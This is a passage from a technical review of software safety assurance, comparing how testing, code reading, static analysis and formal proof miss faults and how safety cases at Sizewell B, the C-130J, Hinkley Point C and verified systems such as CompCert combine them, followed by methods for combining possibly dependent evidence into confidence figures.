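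If classes like these were stable, engineers could use the expected mix of faults in a new program to predict how a pair of methods would perform on it. Littlewood and colleagues tried this for a program in which half of the faults involve the rule. They calculated that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults and that a checker and a tester would miss 19.4%, so the mixed pair would lose its advantage despite a negative covariance.

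This reversal comes from treating all the faults within a class as equally hard to find. They warn that this simplification makes repeated use of one method look better than it is. With the same change in the mix, the miss rates for individual faults give about 23% for two testers and still about 19% for the mixed pair. Rough classes of fault can therefore hide the variation that makes a second method useful.

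### Testing against code reading

More researchers have compared methods one at a time. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) evaluated three techniques on four small programs with 34 faults between them. In code reading, people work out what each part of the program does and compare the result with the specification. In functional testing, they derive tests from the specification. In structural testing, they choose tests that execute every statement, and only then compare the outputs with the specification. The 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students who took part used all three techniques, each on a different program.

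Among the professionals, code reading found on average 1.24 more faults per program than the two kinds of testing, and functional testing found 1.11 more than structural testing. In one group of students, code reading and functional testing did about equally well, and both did better than structural testing. In the other group, the researchers found no significant difference between the methods.

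Later replications found testing more effective than code reading. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran a similar experiment eight times, with 455 students at four sites in Spain and Uruguay. They used three C programs of 146 to 209 lines, each with seven faults. Equivalence partitioning, which groups the inputs in the specification and tests each group, had an average effectiveness of 79%. Branch testing, which aims to take every branch in the code, averaged 78%, and code reading averaged 47%.

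Part of this gap comes from how Juristo and colleagues measured success. Testers only had to produce a test that would reveal the failure, whereas code readers had to report the fault. For testers, Basili and Selby measured revealing a failure separately from reporting it, because people can run a revealing test without noticing that the output is wrong. The replications' measure therefore favours testing, especially when the correct output is hard to work out from the specification. The participants also differed: Basili and Selby found the clearest advantage for code reading among professionals, but the later experiments used only students.

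Neither experiment combined the methods, so their averages do not show which pair would miss the fewest faults. Taken alone, the averages from the replications would favour adding a second tester rather than a code reader. If every fault were equally hard for a given technique, a pair of testers would miss about 4% of faults, and a tester paired with a reader about 11%. Adding the reader would be better only if readers were much better than usual at finding the faults that testers miss.

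Basili and Selby found some evidence that different methods miss different faults. Code reading found more interface faults, where a part of the program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. Functional testing found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong path. Juristo and colleagues used a classification based on Basili and Selby's but found no stable pattern. Two faults of the same type often behaved differently in different programs, and faults that were easy to find in one replication could be hard to find in another. They still recommend using code reading together with testing, because code reading's success varied with the fault.

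These results make it hard to use the York ranking to make predictions about a particular program. The signalling data show that code reading and testing can differ greatly in what they miss, but neither the names of the methods nor a simple list of fault types is enough to predict how they will differ.

### A second tool or a different kind of method

A developer who has already used one method needs to know how often each possible second method would miss the faults that the first one left behind. A method's overall miss rate can be a poor guide to this. The signalling data from both programs give the following figures:

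| Who has already missed the fault | Chance that another person using the same method misses it | Chance that a person using the other method misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A tester | 63% | 39% |
| A checker | 57% | 44% |

Testers missed 48% of faults on average, and a second tester did noticeably worse than that on the faults the first had missed. Checkers missed 43% on average and did slightly better than that on the faults a tester had missed. Changing the method therefore helps, whichever method came first.

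Adding a second technique of the same general kind may help little more than adding a second person. In the replications by Juristo and colleagues, equivalence partitioning and branch testing were about equally effective for every type of fault, although testers derive inputs from the specification for the first and from the code for the second. The two techniques could still miss different individual faults, but their similar averages give no reason to expect much from combining them. Juristo and colleagues suggest instead having several people apply these techniques, because different people found different faults.

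Many automatic tools give the same result every time. If a static analyser always issues the same warnings for the same program, its difficulty function is 0 for the faults it finds and 1 for the faults it misses, so running it again finds nothing new. A second analyser helps only with the faults the first misses, and the two may share blind spots, as the automatic and hand-drawn call graphs of asciinema did.

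A fuzzer chooses inputs partly at random, so another run may find something new. The same is true of a language model that reviews code, if its answers vary from run to run. In both cases, repetition has diminishing returns. Suppose the tool can never find half of the faults, and each run has a 50% chance of missing each of the others. One run leaves 75% of the faults undetected and two leave 62.5%, but more runs can never bring this below 50%. Only a different method can find the rest, and it can do so even if it performs worse on average. A method that finds 40% of the faults the tool can never find, and nothing else, misses 80% of all faults, yet adding it after two runs reduces the undetected share from 62.5% to 42.5%.

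Total detection rates are not enough to choose between tools, because two analysers that each find 40 of 100 known faults may together find anything from 40 to 80. To make a useful comparison, researchers need to run every tool on the same faults and publish the result for each fault. They also need to account for effort, since a new kind of method may look better only because people spent more time on it. Littlewood and colleagues propose comparing amounts of testing and analysis that engineers would consider equally valuable on their own, such as a certain number of test cases and a certain number of hours of an analyst's time.

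### When neither method finds anything

Comparisons like these measure faults that someone eventually found or planted. In a safety case, both methods have usually reported nothing, and the assessor wants to know how likely it is that a fault remains. Overlap between methods can then easily mislead.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Applied to faults, the estimated total is the number found by one method times the number found by the other, divided by the number found by both. The estimate assumes that the methods are independent. The two-type example shows what happens when they are not, for a set of programs with 100 faults in total:

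| Second method | Found by each method | Found by both | Estimated faults remaining | Actual faults remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis with the opposite strengths to testing | 70 | 45 | 14 | 5 |
| Static analysis with the same strengths as testing | 70 | 53 | 5 | 13 |

The estimates rank the two pairs in the wrong order. Two methods may overlap heavily because they have found nearly every fault or because both find the same easy ones, and they may overlap little because many faults remain or because the methods complement each other well. To tell these explanations apart, the assessor needs other information, such as a list of planted faults or failures reported later.

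Planting faults also limits what these experiments can show. The signalling researchers and Juristo and colleagues chose faults that both methods could find. This excludes faults that only one method can detect, which would make a mixture of methods look more useful, and faults that neither can detect, which would make every combination look worse. Basili and Selby studied only faults in the source code and left out mistakes in the requirements, which can mislead both methods.

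The faults left in a finished program are also likely to be harder to find than average, because the developers have already removed the easy ones. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson on eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that test designers are likely to make the same mistakes that programmers commonly make. Two methods may therefore have a low joint miss rate in an experiment but a much higher one on the faults that matter in a safety case.

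Even if the joint miss rate is correct, the assessor's prior confidence matters. Suppose a program has either one fault or none, and neither method raises false alarms. The table shows the chance that a fault remains after both methods report nothing.

| Chance of a fault beforehand | If both methods miss 13% of faults | If both methods miss 5% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 4.8% |

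The better pair more than halves the remaining doubt in each row. But an assessor has more reason to worry about an unreliable developer's program checked with the better pair than about a reliable developer's program checked with the worse pair.

Experiments also cannot establish very low joint miss rates. To show with 95% confidence that two methods together miss fewer than 1 fault in 1,000, researchers would need to test both on about 3,000 representative faults without a single joint miss. The experiments described here used between 16 and 42 faults. Butler and Finelli make a related objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical systems, experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently. They also find the subjective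 arguments for independence too weak to justify the assumption.

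## Testing and analysis combined in real safety-critical systems

The experiments on pairs of methods used small programs whose faults the researchers already knew. Real safety-critical programs are much larger, and nobody has a complete list of their faults. Reports on them can still show what one method found after another had finished, and which inputs the two methods shared.

### The protection system at Sizewell B

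Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in Suffolk, has a computer-based primary protection system that shuts the reactor down when conditions become dangerous. Four divisions of equipment run in parallel, and the system acts only when at least two of them signal for it. A hardwired secondary system, which uses no computers, is the backup.

The operator, Nuclear Electric, could not use the software until the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate had accepted its safety case. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of an official study group (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), explains that this was difficult because no analysis could predict whether software would meet a reliability target, and the inspectorate did not yet regard numerical test results as conclusive. The inspectorate therefore used its special case procedure, meant for equipment whose technology rules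 out the usual justification. The operator had to propose a different justification, normally with several legs. In *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992), two of the inspectors explained how the procedure applied to the reactor. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, an independent design assessment, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production.

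The independent assessment had to examine the finished product. Littlewood and colleagues write that the inspectorate would expect the assessment to include manual and tool-assisted analysis, a review of test coverage, and tests of the hardware and software together with signals like those in real operation.

The static analysis used MALPAS, a set of tools that can show how a program's outputs depend on its inputs along each path. An analyst then compares the result with the specification. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) also cites a Nuclear Electric paper on showing that the source code matched the contents of the memory chips, a comparison that can reveal compiler mistakes.

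The dynamic tests ran the program on real equipment. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe plans to test a representative set of equipment in the second half of 1992, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

The static analysis and the tests were conceptually independent by the York definition, but the safety argument put them in the same leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood, citing the Sizewell B case, describe an argument in which one leg relies on indirect evidence, such as the quality of the design process, and the other relies on an evaluation of the built system using both static analysis and operational testing.

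The inspectorate also wanted developers to trace analyses, tests and inspections back to the requirements specification. This helps reveal requirements that nobody has checked, but it makes the specification a shared input to both methods. The inspectorate asked separately for a demonstration that the specification was correct.

Independence of people and independence of evidence overlapped at Sizewell B. An independent assessor normally examines the legs of an argument without producing any of them, and Littlewood and colleagues warn against confusing the two roles. But Nuclear Electric's assessors used different techniques from the supplier's and produced new evidence, and part of their work became a leg. They put in about as much effort as the developer had, whereas such assessments in defence might cost a few per cent of the development budget.

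### Disputes over the Sizewell B evidence

In January 1993 the British Computer Society sent the inspectorate an open letter. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the society thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. The society also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so errors might remain, and it suggested upgrading the secondary system. Roy White of Nuclear Electric replied that the reactor's overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate answered that it was already addressing every safety issue the society had raised.

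The society and the company were partly discussing different claims. A remaining error would refute the claim that the program was correct, but the plant's safety case could still hold if the error rarely mattered and the secondary system worked.

A second dispute concerned the claim that the protection system would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues report that the assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the system met this figure. The assessors based their judgement on the quality of the development process, analysis of the product and dynamic testing. Others wanted further tests with simulated demands that were statistically representative of real ones. They expected these tests to increase confidence in the same figure, not to justify a lower one.

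The study group found no objective basis for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. About 4,600 such demands without failure would have supported the claim with 99% confidence, provided the tests' assumptions were true. The assessors' agreement had no comparable figure, so nobody could calculate how much the tests would add. Later accounts describe statistical tests of only one of the Sizewell B system's four divisions. Such tests give direct evidence about the software in a division but do not exercise the voting between divisions.

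Each method's contribution is harder to determine. Littlewood and colleagues cite data from Sizewell B, among other sources, as evidence that expert scrutiny can be very effective at finding faults in code, but they add that other faults are very hard to find this way. They also recommended that the organisations involved record their experience in as much detail as possible while people still remembered it. Such a record would allow the methods to be compared only if it showed which method found each fault and whether the others had already had a chance to find it.

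The study group proposed its own ranking of evidence four years before the York paper. Other things being equal, it preferred deterministic evidence to statistical, quantitative to qualitative, and direct to indirect, though it admitted that there were always counterexamples. This ranking concerns the strength of a single item, whereas the York paper's ranking concerns the relation between two items. The study group's only comment on that relation was that researchers still needed to formalise the intuitive idea of independent evidence.

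### Two legs in current nuclear guidance

Britain's current nuclear safety regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still uses a procedure with two legs. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guidance for its inspectors, calls the legs production excellence and independent confidence building. The first leg must show that the developers used good practice from the initial specification to the commissioned system. In the second, a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software and the process that produced it.

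Testing is part of both legs. Production excellence includes a comprehensive test programme, and the independent team assesses that programme and checks the product. ONR highly recommends statistical testing and allows developers to use it in either leg. Kuball (2024), presenting the energy company EDF's approach, includes static analysis, dynamic analysis and black-box testing among the measures a licensee can choose for the second leg. Black-box testers judge a system only by its inputs and outputs. Kuball also notes that an international standard used for the first leg lists black-box testing among its techniques.

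This requirement differs from York's two-item rule. ONR insists on a separate team. It describes the techniques of the second leg as diverse from those used in production, but elsewhere it says only that the checking should "preferably" be diverse. Both legs could therefore depend heavily on tests, and a path analysis and a test series could appear in the same leg. To find out whether a case has conceptually independent evidence, an assessor has to examine the evidence within each leg.

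Under the guidance, a developer who claims a failure probability clearly below about 0.3 per demand should use the two-legged procedure. For a single computer-based safety system, ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest failure probability per demand that anyone can currently justify. ONR generally assumes 95% to 99% confidence for reliability claims. To demonstrate 1 in 10,000 at that confidence by testing alone, developers would need roughly 30,000 to 46,000 representative demands without failure. The guidance recommends that the case for software rest mainly on deterministic methods, with statistical testing in support where appropriate.

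The second leg can weaken the first. If the independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, ONR regards the quality of the production process as questionable, even if the developers have corrected those faults. This is reasonable, since the process may have let other faults through too. Bloomfield and Littlewood point out that if one leg is an argument that a program is perfect, a single test failure in the other leg refutes its conclusion.

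There is no settled rule for how much the second leg can compensate for weakness in the first. Adelard, a safety consultancy, reports in *Nuclear regulations in transition* that it is leading research for the British nuclear industry on the balance between suppliers' evidence and independent assessment.

Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction in Somerset, is combining the same methods as Sizewell B. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to analyse its protection software with MALPAS, and expected this to be the largest formal proof yet completed with the tools (Nuclear Engineering International, *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software*, 2020). Functional testing took place at a facility in Erlangen, Germany. According to ONR (2024), testing has a significant role in the safety justification.

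ONR's *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021) reports that the company building the station reduced the tests of the first version of the protection software to a debugging exercise. Both simulation and tests on the equipment found anomalies, which the company planned to correct in a later version. The company based no safety claim on these tests, but the inspector still found that it had not properly followed its own testing arrangements.

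### Static analysis of the C-130J

The C-130J Hercules is a military transport aircraft with many safety-critical software systems. Granville and Harrison (1998) report that the UK Ministry of Defence commissioned a third-party assessment of the software, using static analysis, shortly before taking delivery. Lloyd's Register analysed about half of the software examined, and Aerosystems the rest. The assessment covered only software at Levels A and B, the two most critical levels in the aviation guidance.

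QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, later published anomaly rates from assessments of military aircraft software, including the C-130J's. SPARK, the last language in the table, is a restricted form of Ada designed to make analysis easier.

| Language | Typical anomalies per 1,000 lines | Worst program |
|---|---|---|
| C | 26 to 167 | 500 |
| Ada | 25 | 50 |
| SPARK | 4 | Not given |

Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share applied to the typical Ada program, it would have one anomaly with safety implications in every 4,000 lines. The total number of anomalies is therefore a poor measure of danger, although the other 99% may still have mattered to maintainers.

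QinetiQ also compared Level A software, which must be tested to the burdensome MC/DC coverage criterion, with Level B software, which need not be. Using static analysis, it found no discernible difference between their anomaly rates. The company concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

This conclusion depends on the code having been tested before it was analysed. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the Lloyd's Register teams, says that, because time was short, the teams had to analyse the code before anyone had tested it (Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*). When another engineer asked whether this applied to all the code, Daniels replied that some of it might have been through the full verification process for certification, but most had not.

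Daniels was recalling work from about two decades earlier and could not speak for every system, but he had analysed some of the software himself and knew of the other teams' work. If he is right, the similar rates at Levels A and B are no evidence against MC/DC, because the additional tests could not yet have led to any fixes. Testing might also have exposed many of the anomalies. Daniels analysed the C program with 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines, in which the design did not match the requirements and the code did not match the design. Tests based on the requirements would probably have revealed some of these mismatches.

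The comparison of languages needs similar caution. Daniels remembers that the program with the lowest rate was the mission computer's, written in SPARK, but its developers may have been more careful, or its task easier to specify. He also says that Praxis, a company that worked with SPARK, typically left fewer than one defect per 1,000 lines with a similar process. The four anomalies per 1,000 lines may therefore include some problems that later checks would have removed and some that were not defects.

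The C-130J work shows that static analysts can find many anomalies in safety-critical code, but not how many of them a completed test programme would have missed.

### A timer fault in a mature control system

*Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, May 2026) comes closer to answering that question because it concerns software already in wide use. It describes an analysis of the input and output modules of an industrial control system. An automatic tool produced 2,462 findings in about 166,000 lines of code. Analysts considered 95 of these significant, combined them into 13 issues, and made recommendations on 8.

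Six of the eight were race conditions, in which the result depends on the order of two events. One affected a timer, whose starting time the program recorded by copying a 32-bit clock in two halves. If the clock's lower half returned to zero between the two copies, the program combined the old lower half with the new upper half, and the recorded starting time was about 65 seconds in the future.

The clock was vulnerable for 100 nanoseconds in every 65.5 seconds. Stroud calculates that a device reading it once a second would encounter the fault about once in 20.8 years. Among 60 devices, one would encounter it about every four months.

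Ordinary testing was very unlikely to find such a fault. A series of 4,603 clock readings at random moments would have about a 1 in 140,000 chance of triggering it, and running one device continuously for a year would have about a 5% chance. Even then, someone would have to notice that the timer was wrong. A second series of similar tests would hardly have helped, whereas the static analysis did not depend on the clock reaching the moment that triggers the fault.

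Whether the finding matters depends on the claim. A fault that affects fewer than two clock readings in a billion can be consistent with a claim that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, but it would refute a claim that the timer is always correct.

The final density of 0.07 defects per 1,000 lines covers only the significant problems that the tool and its users found among the eight kinds of defect they were looking for, not every fault in the software. If the engineers had specified the wrong time limit, for example, the tool could not have detected it. The analysts also relied on judgement to reduce 2,462 findings to 8, so they could have dismissed a real fault along with the false alarms.

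### Testing programs after a proof

CompCert is a C compiler. Its developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs they translate, and a computer checked each step of the proof. Researchers then tested CompCert the same way as ordinary compilers.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the majority was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

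CompCert also had faults, but not in the part its developers had proved correct. Six faults that produced wrong code were in the front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. One of them made CompCert compare signed numbers as if they were unsigned. Two more faults came from the description of the processor used in the proof. The description omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in some instructions, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor cannot represent. The assembler, which runs next, rejected these instructions, so they did not become wrong machine code. The researchers also found a few inputs that made CompCert crash.

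The developers then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. After about six processor-years of testing, Yang and colleagues had not found the newer development version generating wrong code, though they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested. Their random programs omitted some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion.

The tests could expose mistakes in CompCert's formal model because their oracle was the agreement of other compilers, not that model.

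Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined the verified distributed systems IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, and must keep working when some messages or machines fail. The researchers found 16 faults by reading code and testing, so the study does not isolate the effect of testing.

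Eleven of the faults were in unverified code that connected the proved part to the operating system, the network or files. In one system, a crash could leave an incomplete record on disk, and the server would crash again when it tried to read the record during recovery. In another, a duplicated network message could make the stored data inconsistent, because the proof had assumed that messages would not be duplicated. Three faults were in specifications, and two were in tools that supported the verification. A fault in such a tool may let an incorrect program pass as verified.

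The table shows where the faults were, leaving out CompCert's crashes.

| Location | CompCert | Three distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Proved code | 0 | 0 |
| Specification or formal model | 2 | 3 |
| Unverified surrounding code | 6 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 2 |

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for faults in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. This is good evidence that the proofs removed a difficult class of error. It also suggests that tests after a proof should target the proof's assumptions and the boundaries of the verified code. The researchers built testing tools to do this, and the tools could detect 13 of the 16 faults. Tests on a simulated network that never duplicated a message would have made the same assumption as the proof and missed the inconsistency too.

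### Arguments that need both proof and tests

Proof and testing can also support different parts of one claim. *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra, 2013) is a case study on joining the two methods. The chemical plant's trip program can illustrate how such an argument might work.

Suppose part of the program converts a sensor's raw reading into a pressure. A proof shows that the calculated pressure never falls as the raw reading rises. Testers then try the raw readings 1,000 and 1,010. The program gives 150.0 and 150.4 bar, while the correct pressures are 150.1 and 150.5. For every untested reading in between, the calculated pressure must lie between 150.0 and 150.4, and the correct one between 150.1 and 150.5, so the error cannot exceed 0.5 bar.

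The proof supplies the continuity that software normally lacks, and without it the program might give a wildly wrong pressure at 1,005. The tests are also needed to support the claim, because the conversion could rise steadily and still be 20 bar too low throughout.

This is linked support, so the proof and tests do not corroborate each other. The developers would need further evidence for corroboration, such as tests at many other readings against a separately calibrated instrument.

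### Selection and the missing comparison

These cases are not a random sample of safety-critical projects. Organisations usually pay for a second method when the system is especially dangerous, new or controversial. Researchers also have more reason to publish when the method finds something, so a static analysis that found nothing after testing might never be reported. Published cases are therefore an unreliable basis for estimating how often a second method succeeds.

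The fault counts from the C-130J and CompCert also do not measure how good the methods are in general, because the method used first can find the easy faults, leaving the second to find only what remains. On the C-130J, static analysis apparently came first for most of the software, so its large count included easy faults. With CompCert, the proof came first and testing found relatively little.

To test the York ranking, researchers would also have to know what more work of the original kind would have found. The Sizewell B assessors put in about as much effort as the developer. If they had spent it all on additional tests, they might have found some of the faults that static analysis found. For the timer fault, a calculation can partly replace the missing experiment, because the chance of triggering that fault in a test is known. Researchers cannot make such an estimate for most faults.

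A real project could make the comparison at modest extra cost. Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems each analysed half of the C-130J software. If the ministry had given both companies the same small, randomly chosen part of the code, their results would have shown how much a second static analysis added there. A test team working on that part with a similar budget, without seeing either company's findings, would have shown how much a different kind of method added.

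## How assessors rate and combine evidence that may be dependent

Assessors rarely know how often two methods miss the same fault, so they have to judge how much a second item of evidence adds. British standards have called for varied evidence since the 1990s, but they leave most of this judgement to developers and assessors. Researchers have proposed many ways to combine several items of evidence into one confidence figure, and most assume some form of independence.

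### What British standards ask for

The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-55 (1997) covered safety-related software. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe it as an example of a two-legged argument, in which one leg is a logical proof and the other is a probabilistic claim from statistical testing. Both legs may depend on the same specification, as in Littlewood and Wright's model.

The ministry replaced this requirement in 2004 with a new issue of Defence Standard 00-56, which set goals for the safety case and let contractors choose their methods. It encouraged diverse evidence, so that an error in one item would not undermine the whole argument. Later issues kept the goal-based approach. In the 2010s the ministry reused the number 00-55 for a companion standard on programmable elements (software and complex electronic hardware). The 1997 requirements, however, are no longer in force.

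Under SW01, the Civil Aviation Authority's air traffic standard, developers provide direct evidence from testing, service experience or analysis, together with backing evidence. SW01 became part of CAP 670, the authority's safety requirements for air traffic services. Since 2020, providers have also had to follow the software assurance rules in European Regulation 2017/373, which Britain kept after leaving the EU.

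However good their backing evidence, a test report and a proof may still depend on the same wrong pressure limit.

### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR is one simple way to combine items of evidence. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, apply it to a claim that a complex algorithm is correct. They are 90% confident that engineers ran and recorded the tests correctly, but give the tests a strength of 17%, because no finite series of tests could cover everything the algorithm might do. They are 50% confident in a formal proof, because no expert has fully reviewed it, but a correct proof would support the claim completely.

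For two items, the formula is

confidence = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − x₁v₁)(1 − x₂v₂).

Here x is the confidence in an item, v is the strength of its support, and k, called leakage, is the confidence in the claim without either item. If k is zero, the example gives

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17)(1 − 0.5 × 1) = 1 − 0.847 × 0.5 = 0.5765,

or about 58%.

The multiplication assumes that whether one item fails to support the claim is independent of whether the other does. The result is also hard to read as an ordinary probability when leakage is zero. With the tests alone, the result would be 15%, which would mean that an assessor who had seen the algorithm pass its tests still thought it 85% likely to be wrong.

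Hobbs and colleagues use such figures mainly to decide where more work would help. They recommend working on the proof, because 90% confidence in it would raise the total to 91.5%, while complete confidence in the test results would raise the total only to 58.5%.

Now suppose both items rest on the same specification, and neither supports the claim if the specification is wrong. The effect depends on whether the original figures already allowed for the specification being wrong.

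| Chance that the specification is wrong | Confidence if the original figures ignored it | Confidence if the original figures included it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| 10% | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| 20% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| 50% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

The middle column fits the example better. The doubt about the proof comes from the missing review, and a correct proof counts as complete support, so the figures assume that the specification is right. A 10% chance that it is wrong reduces confidence from about 58% to 52%.

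In the last column, only the dependence between items changes, while each item's own support stays the same. Changing the dependence has little effect at first because the tests add so little support. It matters much more when both items are strong. Two independent items that each give 90% support would together give 99%. If half of each item's 10% doubt comes from the same possible error in the specification, the combined support is 94.7%, leaving more than five times as much doubt.

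### Searching a safety case for shared weaknesses

Hobbs and colleagues began their work after someone discovered, when a safety case was already complete, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment. Safety cases are usually structured as trees, which don't show when items on different branches depend on the same equipment or person.

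They therefore added details to each item of evidence, including who produced it, who approved it, when, and with what equipment. They tried this on an invented but realistic railway safety case with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. Their program flagged that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report in less than three hours. The same reviewer had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting those approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by about 68%.

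The authors did not include the specification behind each item among the details they chose, so the program would not have found the shared error in the algorithm example. They acknowledge that the list of possible details is endless, since even a component's supplier could matter.

### Bayesian networks and belief functions

Noisy-OR is often a shortcut for filling in the probability tables of a Bayesian belief network. A fuller network can represent a shared specification as a separate variable, as Littlewood and Wright's does. It then needs no general assumption that the items are independent, but someone has to identify the connection and estimate its strength.

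In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), the specification has a 1% chance of being wrong. A wrong specification raises the chance of an incorrect system from 1% to 50% and lowers the chance of a correct oracle from 95% to 2%. An incorrect system passes testing 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one.

On these figures, the specification is wrong for only about a third of incorrect systems, but for about 70% of the incorrect systems that pass. A wrong specification causes faults and also hides them. A calculation that treated the oracle's errors as unrelated to the system's would leave out this effect.

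Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system would pass 33% of the time, but the probabilities they print give about 14%. Their figure would be right if a bad oracle passed about 83% of incorrect systems instead of the printed 30%. They admit that they made up the probabilities, and they value such models mainly for exploring how changes in one part affect another. Even so, the discrepancy shows that a wrong entry can be hard to notice even in a small table.

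Dempster–Shafer methods divide belief into support for a claim, support against it and an uncommitted remainder. This lets an assessor distinguish weak evidence from evidence that the claim is false. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, describe a method by Ayoub and colleagues that combines a fault tree analysis with test results:

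| Evidence | For the claim | Against the claim | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Test results | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

The method multiplies each part of the belief based on one item of evidence by each part of the belief based on the other, discards conflicting combinations, and rescales the rest. This assumes that the items are independent. If an assessor mistakenly entered the same test results twice, support for the claim would rise from 0.50 to 0.69 without any new evidence. According to Graydon and Holloway, Ayoub and colleagues recognised that safety arguments often violate this assumption but left the problem for future work.

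If no belief counts against the claim, the rule gives the same answer as noisy-OR without leakage, so choosing one over the other does not account for dependence between pieces of evidence.

### Scoring diverse evidence with fuzzy logic

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* (University of Bristol, 2020), Standish developed a tool for choosing combinations of evidence. Standish was concerned that defence assurance could exclude useful technical solutions if it accepted only evidence about the development process. The thesis considers many other kinds of evidence, including testing, service history, source code architecture and staff competence.

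Users rate each item on attributes that include its relationship to other items. The tool combines the ratings with fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this evidence is highly relevant" can be partly true. One rule might be that an item's contribution is moderate if it is highly relevant but has little independence from the existing evidence. An item could meet these conditions to a degree of 0.7, and the tool would combine that result with the results of other rules.

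An assessor can therefore enter a judgement about independence. This is an advantage over noisy-OR, which assumes independence, but the result can be no better than the judgement. If assessors rate tests and a proof as highly independent because the methods look different, the tool cannot separately detect that both use the same specification.

The tool also searches for efficient combinations, taking cost and time into account. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the better candidates. This search tends to favour any pair whose independence someone has overrated, because that pair seems unusually good value. Assessors would need to check the selected combination especially carefully.

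Standish applied the framework to several defence case studies and concluded that diverse evidence can achieve compliance equivalent to a full process-based approach. As with Weaver's assurance levels, a higher score does not show that a safety case is more likely to be correct.

### Counterexamples to the confidence figures

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, and one used weighted averages. Proposers had usually shown that their method gave a plausible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway varied those examples to see whether the answers stayed plausible, and found counterexamples to nine methods.

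Two of the other three methods had no worked example that the reviewers could reproduce. The third, an earlier noisy-OR method by Hobbs and Lloyd, had an example that they found too unclear to vary, so its absence from the list of failures does not count in its favour.

Many of the counterexamples show how strong evidence for one claim can hide a problem with another. In one example, a system has 21 hazards, and engineers enter the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so the proof for that hazard is worthless. Ayoub and colleagues' method averages over the hazards, so support for the system's safety falls only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the system would still be acceptable.

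In another example, a static analysis and a test disagree. The analysis gives 95% belief that the software is correct, while the failed test gives 95% belief that it is not. A method by Duan and colleagues combines these into 49% belief for each, yet still gives 90% belief that the whole system is safe. Adding a weak code inspection that finds no faults makes the result favour the software being correct. Engineers should find out why the test failed, because a compiler setting could have caused a fault that neither the analysis nor the inspection could reveal.

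A third weakness is that the result depends on how analysts divide up the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merge 19 of the 21 hazards into one, without changing the system or its evidence, and report that support falls from 0.765 to 0.079. But the merged example has only three hazards, and their average support is 0.555. The lower figure appears to come from dividing the total by 21 instead of 3. The method is still sensitive to an arbitrary choice, though much less than they report. The merged case would probably remain acceptable by their loose test, which compares support with uncertainty.

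In a method by Zhao and colleagues, confidence in a system's safety falls only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. Another method relies on a questionnaire about whether different people compiled and checked the hazard list, so two engineers known to be incompetent could earn a very high rating by working separately.

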